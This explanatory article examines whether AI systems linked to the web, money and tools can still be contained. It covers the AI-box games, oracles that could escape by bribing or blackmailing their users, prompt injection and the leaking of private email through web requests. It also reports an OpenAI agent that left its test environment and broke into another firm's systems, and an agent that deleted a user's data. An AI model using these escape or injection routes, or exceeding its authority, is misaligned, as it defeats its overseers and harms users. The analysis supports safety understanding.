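# AI systems connected to the internet, financial markets, industrial plants and weapons, and whether they can still be contained and switched off

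## What the "program in a box" assumption says

The "program in a box" assumption is the belief that an artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot do much harm because it is only a program on a computer. On this view, the system prints text, people decide what to do with it, and somebody turns the computer off if anything goes wrong. The practice behind the belief is called "boxing" or containment, and it means using technical barriers outside the system to limit what the system can reach and affect. The belief described the first popular chatbots fairly well. Developers and their customers have since connected AI systems to the internet, money, industrial machinery and weapons, and each connection changes which parts of the belief still hold.

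Most people meet the assumption as a casual remark. Barack Obama, while US president, half-jokingly told *Wired* magazine in 2016 that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord". A moment earlier, in the exchange as republished by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, he had talked about algorithms that might bring down the stock market or go after nuclear codes. The investor Marc Andreessen argued more earnestly, in an essay quoted at length in AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), that AI is mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a Vox article by Joshua Keating that the site QOSHE reposted, starts from the familiar tech-support advice to try turning the thing off.

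These remarks run several beliefs together. There are at least four, and for any particular system someone could go and check each of them:

1. The system affects the world only through people who read its output.
2. Its channels to the world are few, and its operators know them all.
3. Someone is watching those channels.
4. Someone can switch the system off quickly and cheaply.

The claims depend on one another. An off switch helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time. Noticing is much easier when there are few channels to watch and each output has to go through a person before it has any effect.

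Even a system that reaches the world only through its readers can have large effects, because readers act on what they read. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give examples on the book's website. Their page *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* describes a language model whose text brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist, and the many users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a flattering model that OpenAI had withdrawn. Nobody had told either system to rally people. The same page adds that a system could get help from people by paying, tricking, blackmailing or simply asking them, and that it could use the internet directly or run robots.

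Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we just pull the plug?* that the strongest models run in company data centres, so turning off a phone doesn't stop them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that such systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull.

### How text turns into action

A model is the trained core of a modern AI system. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A model does nothing until other software loads it and gives it input, and that software determines where the output goes.

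Suppose a company wants an AI system to pay its invoices. The developer's software gives the model an invoice and descriptions of the actions it can request, including sending a payment. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that asks the software to carry out an action. In this case, it names the payment action, the recipient and the amount. The software attaches a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a computer system, and sends the order to the bank. The software then adds the bank's reply to the model's input, and the model produces its next request. An agent is an AI model run in a loop like this one, choosing actions and seeing the results as it works towards a goal.

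The model still only produces text, but that text now goes first to a program, which carries out the instructions in it. The company can require a person to approve each payment or leave that step out.

Developers can put two main kinds of barrier around such a system. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's code from touching anything outside it. Sandboxes are usually software, so a bug can leave a way out. An air gap is the physical separation of a computer from every outside network, although people may still carry data in and out, and presumably someone still reads the system's output. Neither barrier does much to stop an agent from misusing credentials that its operator gave it on purpose, such as those for making payments.

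### Turing's switch and the AI-box games

People have discussed switching machines off for almost as long as computers have existed. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May 1951, the British computing pioneer Alan Turing said that machines might come to think better than people, and that people might still keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He granted this in passing, without arguing that it would work, to make the point that humanity would feel humbled even so. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines eventually to take control.

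By the early 2000s, the usual proposal had become more careful. The AI would be kept in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky objected that a mind much better than the programmers' would talk them into letting it out. People replied that they could just say no, so Yudkowsky offered to act out the scenario with them.

In the game that became known as the AI-box experiment, two people meet in a private text chat for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. If the gatekeeper keeps the AI in, the AI player pays a small sum. Yudkowsky described the game on a 2002 web page. He played the AI against Nathan Russell in March of that year, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake. Both gatekeepers let the AI out.

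Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after the second game, but reported that the earlier play had followed the rules for the AI's side. The AI player may promise or threaten anything inside the story but may not offer anything real. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason, even a bad one. The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper proposes, so a supposed cancer cure works if the AI player wants it to. Neither side may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

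Three more games followed, for stakes that ran into thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that the AI got out in the first and stayed in the box in the other two, which brought the total to three releases in five games. Yudkowsky then stopped playing.

The gatekeepers had claimed that nothing anyone could type would persuade them to release the AI, and one honest counterexample refutes that. A human played the AI, and if a person can sometimes talk their way out in two hours, a more capable system presumably could too. The games don't seem to support any stronger conclusion. They give almost no information about how often a real guard would give in, because three releases in five games, treated as a sample, are consistent with any true rate from about 15% to about 95%. The gatekeepers also played under several conditions that a laboratory could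 change. In the first two games they risked only a few dollars and a little pride, and before the later games, which had higher stakes, Yudkowsky made sure they could afford to lose the money. They had no colleagues to consult, and the rules forbade them to walk away.

Keeping the transcripts secret makes matters worse, because nobody can check whether the winning arguments would work on a trained guard with far more to lose, or on anyone outside a small circle of people already interested in the subject. Yudkowsky's reason for the secrecy was that readers would tell themselves they would have answered differently. Yudkowsky's only hint about how the games were won is that there was no clever trick. Accounts of the stakes also differ. On the 2002 page, Yudkowsky stood to pay the second gatekeeper $20, but according to a footnote on the book's website, the gatekeeper bet $20 and Yudkowsky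 bet nothing.

Other people have played since, with mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports that Tuxedage won once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, and found enough problems with Yudkowsky's rules to write a modified set. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports another player's loss. These players are volunteers who chose to write up their games, so their accounts do little to narrow the range. Yudkowsky called the 2002 results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which still seems right.

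Under the rules, the AI player won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily released it. Being granted an internet connection that could fetch web pages did not count, although Yudkowsky remarked that a real AI could obviously use one to escape. Developers now give language models that kind of connection, and much more, as an ordinary product feature.

### Sealing the box more tightly

If talking with an AI is dangerous, one response is to prevent communication with it. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this in 2010, when he asked whether the "singularity", a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, could be made leakproof. People would build the AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can get out, watch how it behaves there, and then decide whether to give it access to the real world.

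Chalmers objected to the plan because even watching the system lets information out, and what the observers see affects what they do next. A capable system that knew something about human psychology could get them to release it through its behavior alone, without exchanging a word with them. The designers would therefore also have to keep information from getting in, by having no contact with the system, giving it no human writing to study, and leaving as few clues as possible that its simulated world has designers. Chalmers concluded that no such box would hold a superintelligence, but that an imperfect one was still worth having for the weaker systems that would come first. Language models don't meet the condition on incoming information, because their developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

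Chalmers also noted that pulling the power cord could be a form of mass killing if the systems in the simulation were conscious, and that slowing the simulation down might then be the better choice.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that does nothing but answer questions. This is close to what people imagine when they call a chatbot harmless. Armstrong and colleagues found that even in a perfect box, an oracle could still escape through its answers. It might pretend to be benevolent, or bribe or blackmail the people who consult it. It might also give answers that look useful but eventually lead to its release.

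### Safe but useless

Behind these particular worries there is a more general argument, which does not depend on anyone being easy to manipulate. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. It is easy to stop an AI system from affecting the world. You could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them.
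2. A system in that position is safe, but it cures no diseases and invents nothing.
3. Its builders want those things, so they will open at least one channel.
4. A channel that can carry useful output can carry harmful output as well.
5. The output worth most is the kind that people could not have produced themselves, and this is also the kind they are worst at inspecting.

So usefulness and safety trade off against each other, and a box that gives plenty of both is not available.

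They illustrate this with a system that may talk to only one person, Alice. To build some remarkable technology on its instructions, Alice will have to do many things that she does not fully understand. The system can then act in the physical world through her, even if she is incorruptible.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is true but treats all channels alike, and the critic can rightly reply that some carry far more information than others. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice from 1,024 prepared answers carries ten. A page of English carries perhaps 3,000 bits, at the usual rough estimate of one bit per letter, and a one-megabyte program can carry 8 million. An oracle that can only pick from a list cannot pass on a blueprint or tailored persuasion, and its operators can think through every item on the list beforehand.

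Narrow width is only a partial protection, however. It limits how many different things a system can bring about, but does little to limit how bad any one of them might be. One bit is enough to open a valve, or to tell a doctor that a drug is safe when it isn't. Short answers also add up if people keep asking questions.

The fifth step also has a weakness, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them together, and a small program can check every line of a suitably written mathematical proof, so the user need not trust the source. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that inventions are different, and that verifying that a superintelligence's machine does what it should *and nothing else* would be about as hopeless as auditing the technology of aliens who wanted to trick you. They are probably right about machines that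 far beyond human understanding. But a great deal of useful work is far easier to understand, and a company that asks for a proof, or for a choice between three suppliers, runs a much smaller risk than Alice does. The argument shows that no useful box is perfectly safe, but how dangerous a given box is still depends on how wide its channels are, what they connect to, and whether anyone checks the output before something acts on it.

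### The box that nobody kept

The "program in a box" assumption took for granted that developers would try to contain their AI. Skeptics used to tell Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom of action, and the two spent years explaining why a box would fail anyway. They now call the idea that laboratories might use one "rather quaint". Companies connect their models to the internet and let them run code. They sometimes restrict what the code can do, but the restrictions often fail. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 paper that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks for building on language models. Nineteen of those vulnerabilities allowed an attacker to run code remotely. Smaller firms and hobbyists then connect each new model to every tool they can find.

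Yudkowsky and Soares give a commercial explanation. An assistant that can read a customer's email and use the web earns more than one that cannot, but it also produces far more activity than people could effectively monitor. A company that held back would, they argue, fall behind a less careful one. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigners and their tone shows it, but this part of their case does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence, and anyone can check it against the features that AI companies advertise.

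## How language models gained access to the internet

A language model reaches the internet only through the software that carries out its tool calls. Between 2021 and 2026, developers of this software went from letting models look up web pages to letting them fill in forms, operate whole computers and log in as the user.

### The tool-call loop

An agent that uses websites runs in the same loop as the agent that paid invoices. The software keeps everything from the user's request to the latest result in one long text, which it sends to the model at every turn. It can check each tool call against the developers' rules before carrying it out. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

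Unless the software has a flaw, all of the model's contact with the outside world goes through it, so whoever controls the software can record, delay or refuse any action. A request for a tool that the developers did not include does nothing.

Suppose someone in Leeds asks an agent to book a train to London on Friday, in time for a meeting and for less than £60. The agent might work through these steps:

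| Step | What the software reads | What changes | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the meeting | Friday's calendar entries | Nothing | The user, by not connecting the calendar; the calendar provider |
| 2. Search for trains | Times and fares | No booking yet, but the rail site records the search | The rail site, by blocking the agent; the agent's operator, by not permitting that site |
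| 3. Sign in | The user's saved details and past trips | The site opens a session in the user's name | The user, by withholding the password; the rail site |
| 4. Choose a seat | The price and conditions | The site holds a seat for a few minutes | The rail site; the operator, by not letting the software submit forms |
| 5. Pay | The site's confirmation | Money leaves the user's account and the site issues a ticket | The user, if the software asks for approval; the card issuer; the rail site |
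| 6. Note the trip | Nothing new | The calendar gains an entry | The user, by allowing the agent to read the calendar but not edit it |

In every row, the model produces a few words of structured text. The consequences depend on what the software does with that text. From the third step onwards, the agent acts under the user's name, and the rail site may be unable to distinguish the agent from the user.

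Several parties could stop this booking, but each sees only part of it. A user who gets an approval request at step 5 sees a train and a price, but probably not the cheaper trains that the agent passed over or the text on some page that led to the choice.

Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, is a commercial version of this arrangement. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own browser on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, where it keeps working after the user closes the app. Passwords go into a store that the software can use but the model cannot read. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. A separate system called Sentinel controls everything that Muse sends to the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel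 allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user for approval. All this information comes from Meta, so it is evidence of how the company designed Muse, but not of how well the design works.

The user's approval is the weakest part of such designs. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive actions. Anthropic has met the same problem with its programming agent, Claude Code. Techlicious reports that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests, and that Anthropic speaks of "approval fatigue". The figure does not prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have deserved approval, but a person who has just approved many harmless requests is not well prepared to examine the next one.

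### From reading pages to running errands

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser. At each step, the software gave the model a written summary that included the question and the text of the current page. The model had to respond with one of a short list of commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling, quoting a passage or stopping, and the software ignored anything else. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the model's answers to those written by people who had used the same browser.

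Nakano and colleagues also considered the risks of live web access. A model that could fill in forms, for example, could edit a Wikipedia article and then cite it as a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, the model might discover the trick during training, which would then reward it. The researchers judged the actual risk from WebGPT very low, because it could only send search queries to Microsoft's Bing and follow links that already existed. They wrote that a capable enough system might find a way around those limits, but WebGPT seemed far from capable enough. They concluded that as models improved, developers should face a growing "burden of proof of safety" before giving them web access, even during training.

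WebGPT carried out its commands without human confirmation, since none of them seemed to need it. Later systems could do much more, and their developers came to rely on asking users to confirm actions.

The change began in March 2023 with ChatGPT's plugins, which connected it to outside services. The first ones came from companies including Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable and Slack. The user chose which plugins to switch on, and the model received instructions for using them and could then call them during the conversation. OpenAI described the plugins' actions as responses to a user's "explicit request". OpenAI's own browsing plugin was still similar to WebGPT, as it could fetch pages but not submit forms. Another plugin let the model run code in a sandbox without internet access.

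Before launching plugins, OpenAI asked testers to try to misuse them. The testers found that plugins released without safeguards could be used to send fraudulent email and get past safety restrictions. In response, OpenAI restricted risky behaviour and released plugins gradually. The announcement lists precautions but gives no evidence that they were sufficient, so it is hard to say that the burden of proof had risen much in fifteen months.

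Auto-GPT, a free program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published the same month, took a much looser approach. A user typed in a few goals, and the program ran OpenAI's models in a loop, with tools for searching the web, writing files and running code. By default it waited for the user to press a key before each command. A "continuous mode" removed that check, though the program's instructions advised against using it. Auto-GPT often repeated the same steps and finished little. It mattered mainly because it showed that one person outside the large laboratories could build an agent from a model that OpenAI rented to developers, and could make human approval optional.

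Plugins worked only with services whose owners provided an interface for them. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which removed that limit. The software sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. An agent can then operate nearly any program or website that a person can, whether or not the owner of the program or site planned for that. Anthropic recommended running the agent in a dedicated virtual machine and having a person confirm consequential steps, but developers had to set up both themselves.

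A month later Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred services can take up to 1,000 separate pieces of software without a standard, but only 110 with one, because each application and each service needs only its own half of the connection. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it cannot enforce this. Other companies adopted MCP, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* now cover plugins built on it.

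In 2025 companies sold these abilities to the general public. OpenAI released Operator in January, ChatGPT agent in July and the Atlas browser in October. The search company Perplexity released its Comet browser in July. Atlas and Comet are agentic browsers, which have an agent built in. The agent can work in a browser where the user has already signed in to email, shops and perhaps a bank, so it may not need a password. As a safeguard, agents usually paused for the user's approval before making a purchase or sending a message. Operator also handed control back to the user to type in passwords and card details.

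OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026, let whoever installed it decide whether it had to ask for confirmation before taking risky actions. The programmer Peter Steinberger had first released it under another name in late 2025. Users run it on their own computers, choose a model, and connect it to whatever they like, including their files and email. They send it instructions through an ordinary chat app. There is no company between the user and the agent to enforce confirmation. A model's provider can cut off a user, but the user can switch to another provider or to a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

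According to Axios, Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) describes OpenClaw installations that owners had left exposed to the internet, some of which were generating fake website visits or probing web applications for hidden pages. Criminals had also adapted password-stealing software to collect the keys that OpenClaw stores. HUMAN sells protection against automated traffic, so it has a reason to stress such cases, and it gives no figure for how common they are.

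Muse can access more than any product OpenAI offered in 2023, but Meta restored several of the barriers that OpenClaw's users go without. Agents have been able to reach steadily more, while the checks on each one depend on who built it and how its user set it up.

### Why reading is not harmless

In 2023, OpenAI restricted its browsing plugin to GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page. This roughly limited the plugin to reading the web, rather than submitting forms or making payments. OpenAI noted that the restriction "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some of the risks.

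Every web request sends information as well as fetching it. A request has to include the address of the page, and an address can contain almost any text. Search engines receive people's queries this way. If an agent reads a private email and then requests an address containing a sentence from it, the website's owner receives that sentence. WebGPT was better protected against this than most later systems because it could follow existing links but could not make up an address. However, its search queries were still free text that went to Microsoft.

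Fetching a web page can also change data on the website, although by convention the request used to fetch it, called a GET request, should only retrieve information. Many websites don't follow this convention, and opening a link in an email may be enough to confirm an account or cancel a subscription.

A model receives the user's instructions and the contents of web pages as parts of the same long text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information. Somebody can therefore change what the model does next by adding to a page a sentence that a person would ignore. This is called prompt injection, and OpenAI's testers found versions of it before plugins were released. Developers train their models to disregard such text, which makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule one out.

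The damage a hostile page can do depends on what else the agent can access. An agent with only a browser and no private information may give its user a wrong answer. If it can also read the user's email, the page may be able to get the email out through the agent's next web request, without any tool that looks dangerous. Operators can prevent this by keeping private data away from agents that browse freely, or by inspecting outgoing requests, as Meta's Sentinel does. Either measure makes the agent less useful or slower. A list of the agent's tools also doesn't cover all its channels to the outside world, because information can enter through any page it reads and leave through any address it requests.

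### How much of the web's traffic comes from agents

On 3 June 2026, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people in web traffic. Cloudflare runs a network that protects and speeds up websites, and more than 20% of the web uses it. IBM's *The web's top user?* puts bots' share of requests at 57.6%. Prince had predicted in March that bots would not overtake people until the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

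The bot total covers all automated visitors, although Prince's colleagues Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear present the crossing as a milestone for "agent traffic" in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. It includes the programs that index pages for search engines and those that collect text for training AI models. Rynne Whitnah of IBM doubted that the change was as dramatic as it sounded, since such bots have been numerous for a long time. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* adds that Cloudflare counted only requests for web pages, which leaves out video, games, email and most of what phone apps do. Counting requests also overstates the number of visitors. Whitnah's colleague Sandi Besen pointed out that one question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches.

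Agents that browse on behalf of a particular person are far rarer. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors to websites over 30 days and found that 0.2% were such agents, including Muse and its rivals from OpenAI and Google. Bots made up 44% of visitors, and about one in 300 of the rest was an agent.

This is probably the best available estimate of how much people use agents on the web, and a low figure goes against Packer's interests, since Packer's company sells a service for detecting agents. The estimate may be somewhat low, because the service could have misclassified well-disguised agents as people, and the websites that installed it may not be typical. But the count would have to be fifty times too low for agents to make up even 10% of visitors.

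The growth figures for agent traffic look more impressive because it started from so little. HUMAN Security reports that this traffic grew by 7,851% in 2025, or about eightyfold, but by December it was only 1.7% of the traffic from AI systems. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome measured a rise of 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026. If that is growth over a single quarter and it continued, traffic would quadruple every year. Even then, a share of 0.2% would take nearly three years to reach 10%.

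Agents' actions on websites matter more for containment than the number of agents, and so far agents mostly look at products. In HUMAN's data for 2025, product and search pages received 77% of agent traffic, account pages 8.8%, sign-in pages 5% and checkout pages 2.3%. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports HUMAN's figure for product and search pages in October 2026 as 85%. A small share of traffic at the checkout can still mean many purchases, and the figures don't show how many of them a person had approved.

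In the October data, Muse, which was less than two months old, sent 59% of the agent requests, and Meta and OpenAI together sent 89%. These two companies could therefore stop about nine-tenths of the agent traffic that HUMAN identified. They could not stop self-hosted agents that use other companies' models, and such a count is also most likely to miss those agents.

### Websites that refuse agents

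Website owners can block AI agents, and some have done so. By 20 September 2026, less than two weeks after Meta launched its AI assistant Muse, Amazon had blocked it from shopping in its store. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta refused, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Muse users then saw a pop-up saying that the agent was not authorized to use the site.

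Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' credentials and did not identify itself as an agent. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords, which TechSpot thought partly contradicted Amazon's complaint. Both statements could be true, because Meta's system stores the password but the model never receives it. A shop might reasonably object to another company holding its customers' passwords.

Amazon also has a commercial motive. It earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue, and sponsored listings are less likely to influence an agent that goes straight to the product its user asked for. In an earlier dispute, Amazon argued that outside applications should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. This principle is fair, though it also protects Amazon's advertising revenue.

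Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was over Perplexity's Comet browser. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website, that would have let Amazon recognize the assistant and block it. Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. A federal appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026.

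The decision depended on how Comet's assistant interacts with Amazon's site, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's software as a tool. They did not decide whether Amazon could sue on other grounds, such as breach of its terms of service, or whether a more independent agent would be treated differently.

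Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so its requests reach a shop's website from Meta's machines. Cooley warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't go through the user's computer. If that is right, websites have more legal power over agents that run in a company's data centre, where the company can also shut them down, than over agents on people's own machines.

Websites have several ways to refuse AI agents, most of which depend on recognizing the agent. The oldest is robots.txt, a public file in which a site lists the automated visitors it does not want. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that in late 2025 Amazon added to its file the program that fetches live pages for ChatGPT users. Compliance is voluntary. OpenAI promised in 2023 that its browser would obey such files, but a less scrupulous developer can ignore them.

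A company like Cloudflare can enforce a website's refusal to admit a program by dropping the program's requests before they reach the site. Cloudflare now does this by default on new domains for programs that collect training data. Such blocking depends on identifying the programs, and the names they give are unreliable because some agents hide what they are and some other programs pretend to be well-known AI services. HUMAN Security found that many requests bearing the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity did not come from those services. The restaurant booking service Resy has instead warned customers that it will delete their accounts if they use automated agents.

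Honest labels would not solve the whole problem either. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into another company's systems. In response, Komaitis (2026) argued in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* that the internet's protocols can establish who is connecting, but not whether an agent is acting within the authority someone gave it. The rail site in the earlier example can check that the password and the card are valid, but it cannot detect the user's £60 limit.

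## The Truth Terminal episode of 2024

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, became known in October 2024 as the first AI millionaire. People gave it money even though it had far less access to the internet than a shopping agent has. It could read some of other people's posts and write its own.

The popular version of the story comes largely from an X post by the account AISafetyMemes, quoted in Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...* (2024). According to the post, the investor Marc Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 in bitcoin to help it "escape into the wild", and three months later the agent "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) called this fake news. The $50,000 and the cryptocurrency were real, but the bot did not create the cryptocurrency and owned only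 a tiny part of it.

### How Andy Ayrey built the bot

In early 2024, Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, set up two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus to talk to each other without end. He published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. Blake Dodge, who profiled Ayrey for the online magazine Pirate Wires in 2025, counted 9,000 of them. In one, the two copies made up a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene picture that early web users tricked one another into looking at. Ayrey wrote a paper about the religion, with another copy of Claude as co-author.

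Ayrey then decided to make a model that would talk to Claude in his place. He fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weights model, on his own chats with Claude. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that about 500 megabytes of text had been enough. A coding mistake gave too much weight to moments when something he said had made Claude refuse a request. According to Pirate Wires, he had wanted a copy of his curious and reflective self but got a model that behaved like a crude, attention-seeking teenager.

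The bot started posting on X on 17 June 2024, according to *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*. It posted using the simplest kind of tool call. The model wrote "twitter post" followed by the text into a simulated computer terminal, and other software turned the command into a post.

For three weeks the bot did not mention goatse. It first did so on 8 July, in reply to a user who had asked about "deep shitposts", and it mentioned the subject very often after that. According to the reconstruction, Ayrey had included the goatse paper in the training text, and a model trained on a subject can be expected to bring it up eventually. The reconstruction's comparison to a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, therefore seems too dramatic.

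### Andreessen's grant

Andreessen was one of the bot's early followers. In July, after the bot posted that the two were talking about him buying it and setting it free, he publicly asked it whether a grant would do instead. The bot replied with a list that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for adjustments to the model, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that the bot also proposed a future token that only people who had interacted with it enough could buy.

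Andreessen agreed and sent 0.866 bitcoin, worth just over $50,000. Protos dates the payment to 9 July. The podcast announcement *Truth Terminal – The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) says that the grant "sparked" the bot's ambition to launch a token, but the bot had already proposed launching one to Andreessen while they were discussing the grant.

The bitcoin went to a wallet, and Ayrey had the cryptographic keys needed to spend it. Ettinger found that someone soon moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets, but saw no sign of how the bot might be using the original wallet, if at all. In October Ayrey said he was going to add software to let the bot see its balance, which it presumably could not do before then.

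### How GOAT took off

GOAT is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency named after an internet joke. Its price depends mostly on how much excitement small investors generate about it. Anyone can create a memecoin anonymously on websites such as pump.fun, and someone created GOAT this way within about an hour of a post by Truth Terminal.

According to the reconstruction, the bot posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus at 10:11 pm on 10 October. At 11:17 pm a cryptocurrency enthusiast showed it a new coin of that name, with the ticker GOAT. At 1:16 am Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any. Twelve minutes later it said it endorsed the coin. Squiffs quotes an endorsement that calls GOAT "a funny meme that has people excited".

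The Information, a technology news site, reported that the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey. The times contradict this, at least for the first endorsement. According to Squiffs, traders who had already bought GOAT also coaxed the bot into discussing it, to draw attention to their investment.

The coin's total market value was about $4,000 at launch. It passed $300 million within six days, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), and eventually reached $1.3 billion, according to Pirate Wires.

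The bot's own holdings came from gifts. A user on X asked it for an address on Solana, the network on which GOAT trades, and the bot posted one. Strangers then sent it tokens. By 15 October, the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, and about $21,000 worth of other coins, according to Arkham, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions. Some senders hoped that the bot would mention their coins and push up the price.

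The popular version also appears in research. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes an agent that received a wallet containing GOAT and raised the wallet's value to over $1 million by promoting the coin. It omits that most of the gifts arrived after the promotion had begun, from people who already owned the coin. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) correctly reports that the bot posted first, an anonymous user then made the coin, the bot endorsed it, and traders drove up the price.

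### How much the bot was worth

The market value of a coin is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence. It is not money that anyone has received, and if all the owners tried to sell, the price would collapse long before most of them had been paid.

*The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024) gives a price of $0.85 when GOAT's total value was almost $900 million. That implies roughly a billion coins, so the bot's 1.93 million were about 0.2% of the total. When AISafetyMemes wrote that GOAT was worth $150 million, the bot's share was worth about $300,000. The share passed $1 million on 20 October, when the price reached $0.52. At GOAT's peak total value of $1.3 billion, the same coins would have been worth about $2.5 million.

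Any larger fortune must have come mostly from other coins. Fans and swindlers made thousands of them in the bot's honour. The most successful was Fartcoin, which reached a total value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. Pirate Wires calls the bot a multimillionaire because of gifts of such coins. All these values are on paper. In late October, Lazar thought enough people were trading GOAT for the bot's holding to sell for a good part of its quoted price. That is plausible for 0.2% of a coin, but it is only an estimate. Andreessen's bitcoin is the only large sum that could clearly have been exchanged for its full value in cash when it arrived.

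Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had proposed in 2023 that the new test of an AI system should be whether it could make a million dollars. Some of the bot's admirers thought it was about to pass, but it had not traded or sold anything. Its coins were gifts from people who hoped to profit from the publicity, so they were poor evidence of business ability.

Ayrey reported owning 1.25 million GOAT himself, about two-thirds as many as the bot. Lazar valued Ayrey's holding at more than $800,000.

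### Attacks on the bot and its keeper

Once a mention by the bot could raise a coin's price, people tried to get it to mention coins. On 21 October it briefly endorsed a coin called Russell, whose price rose 30% within hours. It also posted about a coin because someone had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches" were promoting coins, meaning that every continuation the model produced advertised one. He eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's contact with cryptocurrency traders.

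These were prompt injections, and they changed what the bot posted. Many people also tried to persuade it to send them its money. These attempts were pointless because the model did not have the keys to the wallet and, as Lazar points out, could act only through Ayrey.

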